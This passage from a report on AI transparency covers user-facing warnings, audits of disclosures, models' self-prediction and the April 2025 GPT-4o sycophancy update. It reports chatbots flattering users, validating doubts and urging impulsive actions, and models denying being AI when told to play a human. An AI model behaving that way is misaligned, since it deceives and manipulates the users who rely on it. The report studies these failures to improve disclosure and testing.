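The test conditions favoured the colours. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the hard comparison, so the red marks tended to fall on real errors and asking again tended to produce the right answer. A real chatbot may give a false figure with high confidence, or repeat its mistake when asked again. The experiment also used GPT-3, a very old model by now.

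Bo and colleagues tried a similar method with much less success. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After giving their own answers, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. For one group, the researchers highlighted the words that the model had assigned a low probability. Another group saw advice that only implied the answer and had to work it out. A third saw the normal advice followed by a reminder to verify it.

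All three methods reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but highlighting and implied answers tended to reduce reliance on good advice too. Only the reminder improved the ratio of good to bad reliance, and only on the logic questions, where people still didn't give significantly more right answers. In some groups, people became more confident after making the wrong decision about whether to follow the advice.

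A plain reminder did best, which is surprising given how badly banners have done elsewhere. But participants saw the reminder no more than four times, directly after advice on a problem they had already tried to solve. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last in long-term use, because people would get used to the reminder.

Highlighting probably worked for the cars because people could check a specific claim, such as a red "47.2" in a list of measurements, with another search. It probably failed here because a pink word in the middle of a logical argument may only mean that the model could have phrased the sentence differently, and the researchers had deliberately chosen problems that people couldn't look up.

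The designs that improved decisions gave people information they could use when deciding. Bhattacharya and colleagues told people how accurate the adviser was on the task at hand, while Kim and colleagues and Spatharioti and colleagues drew attention to particular answers or figures that people could check. The banner about flattery didn't show people which replies to doubt or give them a way to test those replies. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different tasks and nobody has yet tested all the designs side by side.

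Adding information to an answer isn't enough to help people judge whether to follow it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a controlled experiment in which explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, presumably because a fluent explanation is persuasive in either case. Motivation isn't enough either. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers gave people an AI that was usually wrong. Paying them to be right raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people achieved without the AI.

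Osprey's provider could therefore improve its warning about references by having the software look up each book in a library catalogue. Next to any book it can't find, it could write "We could not find this book", with a search link. This would be far more useful than a general warning, although some real books would get the label too.

Users can't check a catalogue to find out whether Osprey is flattering them. The best available substitute may be a button labelled "Show the best case against my view", so that they don't have to remember to ask for it. The provider could test the button by having people discuss some true claims and some false ones with Osprey, then counting how many of each they still believe. If the button makes people give up true beliefs as often as false ones, it is only making them less sure of themselves.

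### What disclosure costs in trust

Companies sometimes worry that openness about AI will drive people away. Some evidence from news publishing supports this worry. Studies have found that readers rate headlines as less accurate if a label attributes them to AI, even when the headlines are true. Researchers call this the transparency dilemma.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested whether a notice's effect on trust depends on how much detail it includes. They recruited 40 people to read short news articles produced with different amounts of AI. Everyone first read four articles without a notice. One group then read articles with a single line about the use of AI, and the other read articles with a paragraph describing what the AI had done, with a note that a human had reviewed the text and an address for reporting errors. The researchers excluded six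 people who hadn't noticed or read a notice despite being instructed to read it.

Only the detailed notice lowered trust, and only for lifestyle articles, where the average score fell from 9.9 out of 15 without a notice to 9.2. With the one-line notice, it was 10.2. For political articles, the score was between 10.6 and 10.7 with either notice or none. Readers said they would subscribe to the publication in 50% of cases without a notice, 44% with the one-line notice and 28% with the detailed one. The overall drop with the detailed notice was not quite statistically significant.

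Yet when Prajod and colleagues showed 34 people both the one-line and the detailed disclosure, 22 preferred the detailed one. Those 22 thought it was more open and liked having someone to contact. Of the 11 who preferred the one-line version, 8 suggested adding a way to get more detail on request.

That is very close to layered disclosure, so the study seems to support it. A short notice would avoid the loss of trust, and a link would satisfy people who want to know more. But nobody in the experiment saw a layered notice, and each group had fewer than 20 people. The detailed notice also differed from the short one in content as well as length. One version revealed that AI had drafted substantial portions of the article, which might put readers off even in a short notice. And a notice about how someone wrote an article is quite different from a warning that a chatbot makes things up.

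If detail lowers trust, a company could misuse layering by putting unwelcome facts one click down, where few people will see them, to keep its customers' confidence. But one purpose of disclosure is to reduce trust where people trust a system more than is warranted.

In the other experiments, any loss of trust was small or too uncertain to detect. Providers may care more about whether people come back. Participants who saw a warning about flattery were slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. In the medical experiment, the phrase "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's wish to use the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, although it helped them get more answers right. A provider that tracks only usage might therefore remove a feature that helps its users.

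### Choosing products and holding companies to account

These results count against relying on a banner to protect people from a chatbot's behaviour, which matters because lawmakers have proposed such labels. To reduce flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot, for instance by having it offer several points of view or ask questions before it takes the user's side. A provider can add a warning as well, but a warning without changes to the chatbot's behaviour does very little for users.

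The experiments are much less informative about how people choose between products. None of them showed people accurate descriptions of two chatbots and asked which they would rather use. The news study's question about subscriptions comes closest, but it concerned one publication at a time. A warning that slightly lowers someone's opinion of a chatbot may not change what they do during a conversation, but it may still be enough to make them choose a similar chatbot at the same price.

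Accountability doesn't depend on ordinary users changing their behaviour, so experiments on users can't measure it. Measuring it would require comparing what companies do to their models before and after they have to publish figures such as Osprey's rate of agreeing with wrong statements.

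## Checking that the disclosure is true

A company that publishes how often its chatbot fails has usually run the test, chosen which results to report and written the disclosure itself. It has good reason to prefer a flattering result. Outsiders who have compared disclosures with what the companies' software does have found frequent errors, and in many cases the companies don't seem to have known about them. A company therefore has to check its disclosure before publishing it, and outsiders need a way to check it afterwards.

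### How a disclosure can be wrong from the start

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests on general text, it was right 53% of the time, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model only to classify academic writing, though it marketed the tool for everyday text as well. Even a correct accuracy figure for academic writing would be of little use to a blogger who wants to check everyday text.

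A test result can also come from a version that users never get. The same month, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a second-place score on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked far lower.

Smaller differences matter too, because people use a model together with its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before every conversation), tools and filters, and a safeguard may exist in only some of these combinations. For example, Anthropic's extra instructions about self-harm are in the Claude app, so people who use the same model through another company's product may not get them.

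Selecting results can mislead readers even if every published number is real. Suppose that 6 in 100 of Osprey's references are fake, and its provider checks 200 references on each of five occasions. Through chance alone, the lowest of the five results will be about 4 in 100 on average. A provider that publishes only that result has reduced the apparent failure rate by a third without improving anything. (The figures are invented.)

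The last kind of error comes from condensing. Anthropic's hub entry for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reported better honesty but left out the test on which the model did worse. A writer can make the same error in a single phrase, by shortening "corrected the user in 78 of 100 conversations" to "corrects you when you are wrong".

### Four checks before publication

The provider should first trace each sentence to a dated piece of evidence. For a failure rate, the evidence is a test result. For "The company trains on your chats unless you switch this off", someone has to switch the setting off and confirm that the chats stay out of the training data. The provider should cut any sentence for which nobody can find evidence.

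The second check compares the system in the test with the one in the product. For Osprey's claim that it goes along with a false statement 32 times in 100 when people insist, the comparison might look like this (all details are invented):

| | In the test | In the product |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Osprey 3.1 | Osprey 3.1, then a smaller model once free users reach a daily limit |
| System prompt | Version of 4 June | Version of 18 June |
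| Tools | Web search off | Web search on |
| Language | English | 40 languages |

None of the four rows matches completely. The provider can rerun the test on what people use or narrow the claim to the conditions it tested. The model row is the easiest to overlook because some products pass certain requests to another model, as Claude Fable 5 did after Anthropic replaced its hidden safeguard.

Next, someone outside the writing team should try to prove the page wrong. A single failure refutes "Osprey always tells you that it is an AI", but it doesn't refute a claim about a rate. To challenge a rate, the tester has to find a common situation in which Osprey does much worse, such as conversations in Welsh.

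The provider can work out in advance how many attempts to ask for. If a claim fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a claim fails in one of every 50 conversations on average, a tester has a 64% chance of seeing it fail in 50 conversations and a 95% chance in 150. A tester who knows where chatbots tend to go wrong should need fewer.

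Finally, a named person signs off each claim, and the provider records the date, the evidence and the attempts to refute the claim. That person needs the authority to stop publication, because otherwise the signature only identifies who to blame.

### What audits of app privacy labels found

Phone apps provide the best evidence on how accurately companies describe their own software. Since December 2020, Apple has required App Store developers to fill in a privacy label. Like the "nutrition label" of 2009, it lists the data an app collects and why. In 2022, Apple said it had not verified what developers wrote.

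*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the privacy labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data the apps sent over the internet when run. It found mismatches in 3,423 apps, or 67%. The most common fault, in 3,281 apps, was leaving collected data off the label. The share across the whole App Store is probably lower, because the researchers chose apps partly for their use of sensitive data or for disagreements between their labels and privacy policies.

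Other audits have produced very different rates. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) cites one in which 16% of 1,687 iPhone apps sent data they had not declared. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites another in which 81% of nearly 5,000 Android apps misrepresented their practices. The rate depends largely on which apps researchers choose and what they count as an error. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites a finding that 80% of apps claiming to collect no data contained at least one tracker library, which is ready-made tracking code. An app can contain such code without using it, so this is weaker evidence than recording what the app sends.

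Newer kinds of disclosure don't seem to have solved the problem. *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested 324 Apple Vision Pro apps for 20 minutes each. Of the 247 apps that sent any data, 188 had at least one disclosure fault, and developers had not properly disclosed 61% of the privacy-related data flows.

Vision Pro apps can have three disclosures: a privacy policy, a label and a machine-readable file called a privacy manifest, meant for Apple's reviewers and their software. The extra layers did not make the disclosures more accurate. Xiong and colleagues found faults in 58.0% of the apps they tested, compared with 58.6% in an earlier study of Meta's Quest headsets, which have fewer such disclosures. For 23 of the 84 apps with a manifest, the developers declared no tracking, but the apps sent data to known tracking companies. The machine-readable system cards that Sidhpurwala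 and colleagues want could be wrong in the same way.

Much of the trouble comes from code that developers get from other companies. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides from such companies on how to fill in the labels, and 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. One analytics company's code collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide did not tell developers to declare this, so a developer who followed it carefully would have published a false label.

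Correcting the labels is slow. Xiong and colleagues found contact details for 119 developers and received ten replies. Two developers agreed to improve their disclosures, and five argued that their labels already covered the data. Apple reproduced the findings.

A library that puts Osprey on its website depends on Osprey's provider in the same way. Software built around chatbots has a poor early record. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) cites audits of the add-ons that connect customised versions of ChatGPT to outside services. The audits found that only 5.8% of the add-ons disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy.

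No audit of similar size seems to compare chatbot companies' claims about behaviour with independent tests. Such an audit would be harder because a chatbot's measured rate of flattery depends on the questions, the version and the grader, whereas an app either sends a device's identifier or doesn't.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The best-known scorecard for AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can build many products on.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use.

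The average score was 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. A middle group of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, averaged 36. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the top three, all sell mainly to businesses, and the companies behind the best-known chatbots disclosed much less.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the 17-point drop in 2025 isn't a direct measure of the change in disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. The researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency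 Index* (2025).

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows item by item how strict the scoring is about wording. Anthropic wrote that it cleaned its training data using several methods, "including deduplication and classification". It got no point for this, partly because "including" leaves readers unsure whether the list is complete. Anyone writing a summary page could usefully apply the same rule and make clear whether each list is complete.

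The Index scores whether a company discloses something, so a false disclosure could earn the same point as a true one. Anthropic got a point for naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and explaining how websites can keep it out. The indicator does not require anyone to test whether the crawler stays out of those websites.

A high score is also weak evidence that a company serves ordinary users well. The indicators include water use and the company's organisation chart. The first two editions also covered whether lay readers could understand a company's description of its risks, but the 2025 list has no separate item for this.

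The Index is more useful for showing whether outsiders could check a company's claims. Wan and colleagues report that companies often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training may score well by recalling the answers, so without this information readers can't tell what a high score means.

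### Asking the chatbot about itself

Users who ask the chatbot about itself instead of reading these documents will get a fluent answer, whether or not it has any basis.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. In nine sets of tests on subjects such as flattery, lying under pressure and breaking rules, they measured how often each model misbehaved in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real rates and 0 means they show no such pattern.

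| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models, without asking this one | 0.53 |

The models had some idea of how AI systems behave but showed almost no special knowledge of themselves. The questions about flattery, for example, were about how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its answers could not show where it was more likely to give in.

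The models also predicted their own behaviour too favourably. The rates of harmful behaviour they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Larger models did not predict their own behaviour significantly better than smaller models did.

A general answer can still be right about which academic subjects a model finds hard, because models tend to struggle with the same ones. But a model asked "Do you flatter people?" will probably describe chatbots in general, and do so more kindly because the question is about itself. A different model may be a better source if it has the evidence. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own past test results, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same results.

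Models are also poor judges of whether they can do a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In a second experiment, the models saw the results of their earlier attempts at tasks chosen so that they would fail half the time. Some became more cautious, but all still predicted success more than half the time. The study tested models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

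A model may also get its own name and version wrong. It learns from text written mostly before its release, so it may not have this information unless the provider supplies it in training or in the system prompt. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves, and cites cases of GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested models with indirect questions designed to confuse them about their identity. Some models almost never gave a wrong identity, while others usually did, and newer versions did better than older ones from the same company. Ordinary users ask more directly, so they should see fewer mistakes.

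The most basic question a user can ask is whether they are talking to an AI, and the European Commission expects chatbots to answer it truthfully. Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, put 20 versions of the question to six models in text and two in voice. They varied the system prompt and repeated each combination ten times.

In text, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time when given an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt, though one did so much less often. Giving the model a human character to play cut the rate to under 50% for most models. When the prompt told the model to hide that it was an AI, every text model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a general instruction to be open about being AI did not reliably fix this, as the rate stayed below 25%.

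One of the two models admitted to being AI more often in voice than in text, and the other's results were mixed. The tests covered single questions in English, so they don't show what happens if a worried user keeps asking.

A sentence like "Osprey will tell you it is an AI if you ask" could be true in Osprey's own app and false in a product where another company has given it a human name and personality. Before publishing the sentence, the provider should test it with prompts that assign Osprey a human persona. The provider should also have ordinary software display the version number, so that users don't have to rely on the chatbot to report it.

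### Who could check from outside

An outside auditor can repeat a provider's tests and look for results the provider left out. Some of this takes little work. Looking up 500 of Osprey's references at three minutes each would take one person 25 hours (an invented estimate). Checking for unpublished results is harder, because the auditor needs access to internal records and the provider has to protect trade secrets and personal data.

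How auditors are paid affects what they report. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor is using the arrangement that led to more false reports in Gujarat.

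A certified label summarises an audit in a mark that users can read at a glance. One person interviewed by Fischer and colleagues called their sample AI label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true." Interviewees' trust depended heavily on the credibility of the organisation behind the label, but they disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify themselves.

Experience with other labels favours outside testing. In 2010 US government investigators submitted 20 invented products to Energy Star, the federal label for efficient appliances. The programme, which relied largely on manufacturers' word, approved 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. It soon began requiring independent tests. Such tests cost manufacturers money, and AI systems would have to be retested far more often than refrigerators.

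Paying for a certificate may also appeal most to companies that need to look trustworthy. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

Buyers also need to know what a certificate covers. Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification is useful to business customers because it shows that an organisation has procedures for handling AI risks, but it doesn't show that Osprey's failure rates are correct.

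Regulators, unlike private auditors and certifiers, can demand documents from companies that refuse to cooperate and order them to correct false claims. Enforcement takes public money and skilled staff, and it often happens only after people have relied on the claim. The FTC ordered Workado to stop advertising the accuracy of its AI-text detector without reliable evidence, and to keep any such evidence on file. By then, customers had used the detector to judge whether other people had written their work themselves.

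## Keeping it current when the system changes

A summary page that passes every check still describes only one version of a chatbot, and providers change their chatbots often. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company replaced or updated ChatGPT's everyday model at least seven times between March and October 2026. If Osprey's provider does the same without updating its summary page, statements that were true when written can become false.

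### What can change under the same name

Retraining is the most obvious cause of changes in a system's behaviour. The provider trains the model further and puts the result in the product, often under the old name. But an unchanged model can give different answers if the provider rewrites its system prompt, reduces its reasoning time, or changes its memory of earlier chats, its tools or its safety filters. The provider may also route some requests to another model.

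The table gives a ChatGPT example of each, taken from the ChatGPT release notes and a separate OpenAI page, *Model Release Notes*.

| What changed | Example | How OpenAI told users |
|---|---|---|
| Training | An update to GPT-5.5 Instant, 24 June 2026 | Release note listing improvements |
| System prompt | A more conversational personality for GPT-5.2 Instant, 22 January 2026 | Release note |
| Thinking time | A cut for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 10 January 2026 | Release note 25 days later |
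| Routing | A new fallback for people who reach their usage limit, 6 July 2026 | Release note, but the fallback isn't in the list of models |
| Memory | Automatic updating of what ChatGPT remembers, 4 June 2026 | Release note and a notice in the product |
| Tools | Removal of canvas, a writing workspace, from two models, 28 May 2026 | Release note |
| Safety filters | Monitoring that can pause a conversation with GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Part of the release note for the new model |

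Users usually hear about new tools and memory features, because the provider wants people to use them. They hear less about routing and filters, which they may have no way to notice. The table is also biased in OpenAI's favour, since it can only include changes that the company chose to list. For example, Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 only in the system card.

A model's name is a poor guide to what has changed. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but not in its Work and Codex tools, so the same name referred to two different models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 compares the new model with "gpt-5-instant-oct3", a dated version that users knew as GPT-5 Instant. Anthropic has been more open about system prompts and has published dated copies of those in its Claude apps since 2024.

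Providers sometimes change a system by accident. When OpenAI cut thinking time in January 2026, it also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake, so people who had chosen it got less thinking than they had asked for until 4 February. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three infrastructure bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Providers can't announce changes they don't know about, so they also have to test the product between releases.

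### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, is the best-documented case of a chatbot changing while keeping the same name. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and the model learns to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

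The tests before launch did not reveal the problem. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but there was no launch test for it, and the safety tests mostly covered users with bad intentions. Some expert testers did report that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, giving more weight to the test results and user feedback than to those testers' unease.

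Events then moved quickly:

- On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- By 26 April, as The Decoder (2025) reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", which is slang for flattering people.
- On Sunday 27 April OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
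- On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- On 2 May it published its full account.

OpenAI found that in those few days the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

In its release note of 25 April, OpenAI said GPT-4o was better at saving memories and at science and maths problems. It also described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The model also agreed with users too much, but OpenAI did not mention this in the note.

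Update notes normally gave little detail. In its November 2024 entry for a GPT-4o mini update, OpenAI told users only that it had updated the model and which plans had the new version. In August 2024, OpenAI had written that it would like to explain exactly how a new version's answers differed, but that how to measure and communicate the differences was still a research problem.

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI admitted two communication errors. It had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its release notes also had too little information. It promised to communicate about updates "whether 'subtle' or not", and to include known limitations when announcing even small ones. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

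The promise to disclose limitations can cover only those the provider knows about. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had no figure to publish in April, but it could have reported its testers' unease. A provider in that position could write, "Some of our testers found this version's tone slightly off. Tell us if it agrees with you too easily." This would have embarrassed OpenAI somewhat, but it would have given users a reason to be careful while that version was in use.

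### How far OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI has mostly kept the promise to announce small updates. Ten days after making it, the company listed a change to GPT-4o's instructions that only helped the model start the image tool when asked for a picture. But there have been lapses. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model, released less than a week before, because automatic monitoring had detected more flagged content. The notes have no entry for that version's release. The cut in thinking time is another lapse.

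Users also have to know which page to read. The updates of 24 June and 6 August 2026 are in the general ChatGPT release notes but missing from the Model Release Notes, the page for listing model changes.

OpenAI has been much worse at keeping its promise to explain limitations. It did this well in June 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's voice mode and warned, under the heading "Known Limitations", of occasional drops in audio quality and rare sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music. But its notes on updates to the everyday Instant models from October 2025 to June 2026 listed improvements and no known weaknesses in the models' behaviour.

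One of these releases, GPT-5.3 Instant, had known weaknesses. OpenAI released it on 3 March 2026 and described it in the release note as giving more accurate answers with fewer unnecessary caveats. In the limitations section of the launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company says that answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean can sound stilted and that it is still working on tone.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published a day earlier, contains worse news. The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, in tests on self-harm and on sexual content that OpenAI forbids. In the PDF version, OpenAI gives the share of safe replies, which converts into these failure rates:

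| Test | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Forbidden sexual content | 7.4% | 13.4% |
| Help with violent crime | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Graphic violence | 14.8% | 21.9% |

OpenAI adds that the last two rises have low statistical significance, so they may be due to chance.

The model also scored slightly lower on HealthBench, a test with 5,000 realistic health conversations (54.1%, down from 55.4%). Its largest drop, about ten percentage points, was in asking for relevant details before referring someone to a doctor. Yet in the launch post OpenAI reports 26.8% fewer made-up claims when the model used the web to answer questions in high-stakes fields, including medicine. The two results come from different tests, and someone who asks ChatGPT about medicines would want to know both.

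OpenAI had promised to tell users "the good and the bad", but it left the self-harm result out of the release note for GPT-5.3 Instant. The omission has a reasonable defence. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, and it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. GPT-5.3 Instant also did better on that test than GPT-5.1 Instant, which failed 12.6% of the time. Even so, a single sentence would have been enough to tell users: "In difficult tests, this version gave more unsafe replies about self-harm than the last one, though we didn't see this in a trial with users."

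OpenAI has been more specific about changes to its Model Spec. In its October 2025 note, for example, it named the sections it had added on delusions, mania and emotional reliance. This detail is useful, but users still can't tell from it whether or when ChatGPT itself changed.

### Withdrawing a model

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some people had become attached to the model and its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) later said some customers needed more time to move their work to another model and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

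So people missed a milder form of the agreeable manner that had caused the trouble in April. Users may feel they have lost a companion when a model becomes less flattering, though the provider may see the change as a plain improvement. The provider needs to tell people about this kind of change in advance, even if all its tests show the new model is better.

On its second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model on 13 February. At the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

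The notice has since become longer and more predictable. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that models will generally remain in ChatGPT for 90 days after it releases a successor, with exceptions such as the 30 days it gave for GPT-4.5. Paying customers benefit most. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, they could keep the previous model for three months, while people on the free plan had to switch as soon as the new one reached them.

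Business customers get extra time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April 2026. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that keeps some older models available for a limited transition period. Anthropic's policy has been to give developers who build on its models at least 60 days' notice.

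When OpenAI retires a model, it moves old conversations to the replacement. Someone who returns to a long conversation about a family dispute may then get advice from a model with a different temperament. A line in the conversation, such as "A newer model is answering from here on", would reach that person far more reliably than a release note.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

People often suspect that a chatbot has got worse without any announcement, and this is difficult to test properly. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in July 2023, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers had apparently fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had declined.

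The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the paper had found changed behaviour, which isn't the same as lost ability. Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They argued that GPT-4 had been mostly guessing, and that its usual guess had switched from "prime" to "not prime". In the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The marks stopped the code from running directly, and the test didn't check whether the code between them was correct.

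Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added numbers that were not prime. Accuracy on the mixed set still fell, from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing. The reply therefore explained much, but not all, of the original result.

These models were retired long ago, but the dispute is still useful to anyone who writes an update note. The formatting marks broke any software that ran GPT-4's code automatically, however well GPT-4 could program. A note saying "Osprey now puts formatting marks around code" would help a company with such software, but "Osprey is now better at coding" would not, even if it were true.

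The prime numbers also show how a one-sided test can go wrong. If Osprey's provider tests for sycophancy using only false statements, a model that disagrees with every statement will get a perfect score, so the test needs true statements as well.

### Testing every version

Osprey's provider should keep a fixed set of tests, with at least one for every claim about behaviour on its summary page. It should run them on the whole product, as users get it, whenever it changes the model, system prompt, routing, tools or filters. Running them weekly as well would help to catch accidental changes.

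If the test changes between versions, the results aren't comparable. In one system card, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers shouldn't directly compare scores from different cards. A provider that improves its grader should therefore regrade the old version's replies. It should also read some of the failures before announcing anything. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score for hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

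A fixed set of tests can catch only the failures somebody thought to include, and OpenAI's tests in April 2025 had no question about flattery. The provider therefore still needs testers who simply talk to the new version, and it needs to take their concerns seriously even when they can't quantify them. User complaints can also reveal failures. The provider should then add a test for each new kind of failure.

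### How large a change matters

Suppose the set includes 1,000 everyday requests for advice or feedback, such as comments on a business plan. Graders judge 8% of Osprey 3.1's replies sycophantic, and 11% of those from the new version, 3.2. This test is separate from the earlier one on false statements, and all the figures are invented.

Part of the rise may be chance. With *n* prompts per version and rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is roughly:

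(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *n*}

Here the estimated rise is 3 points, plus or minus 2.6, so the true rise is plausibly between 0.4 and 5.6 points. The provider can be fairly confident that Osprey has become more sycophantic, but can't be confident about how much.

With 200 prompts per version, the interval would run from −2.7 to 8.7 points. Because it includes zero, the provider might report "no significant change". That would be accurate but misleading, because the rate could also have doubled. A provider that didn't want to find problems could avoid finding them by running small tests.

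Even 1,000 prompts per version are slightly too few. If the true rates were 8% and 11%, a test of that size would miss the rise more than a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,500 prompts per version, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing two texts.

An easier way to get a clearer answer is to give both versions the same prompts and count those where only one version fails. Suppose both versions fail on 60 of the 1,000 prompts, only the old one fails on 20, and only the new one fails on 50. The failure rates are still 8% and 11%, but the interval for the difference narrows to between about 1.4 and 4.6 points, because prompts that both versions pass or both fail no longer add noise.

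Statistical significance shows that a change is probably real. The provider still has to decide whether it is a material change, meaning one large enough that its earlier description is no longer true or complete. For Osprey the rule might be:

- Update the summary page whenever a published figure is no longer accurate.
- Notify users in the product if a harmful behaviour has become more common by at least a quarter and the interval excludes zero.
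- Run more prompts if the interval includes zero but also includes a rise of that size.
- Always notify users before Osprey gains the power to do something new on their behalf, such as sending emails.

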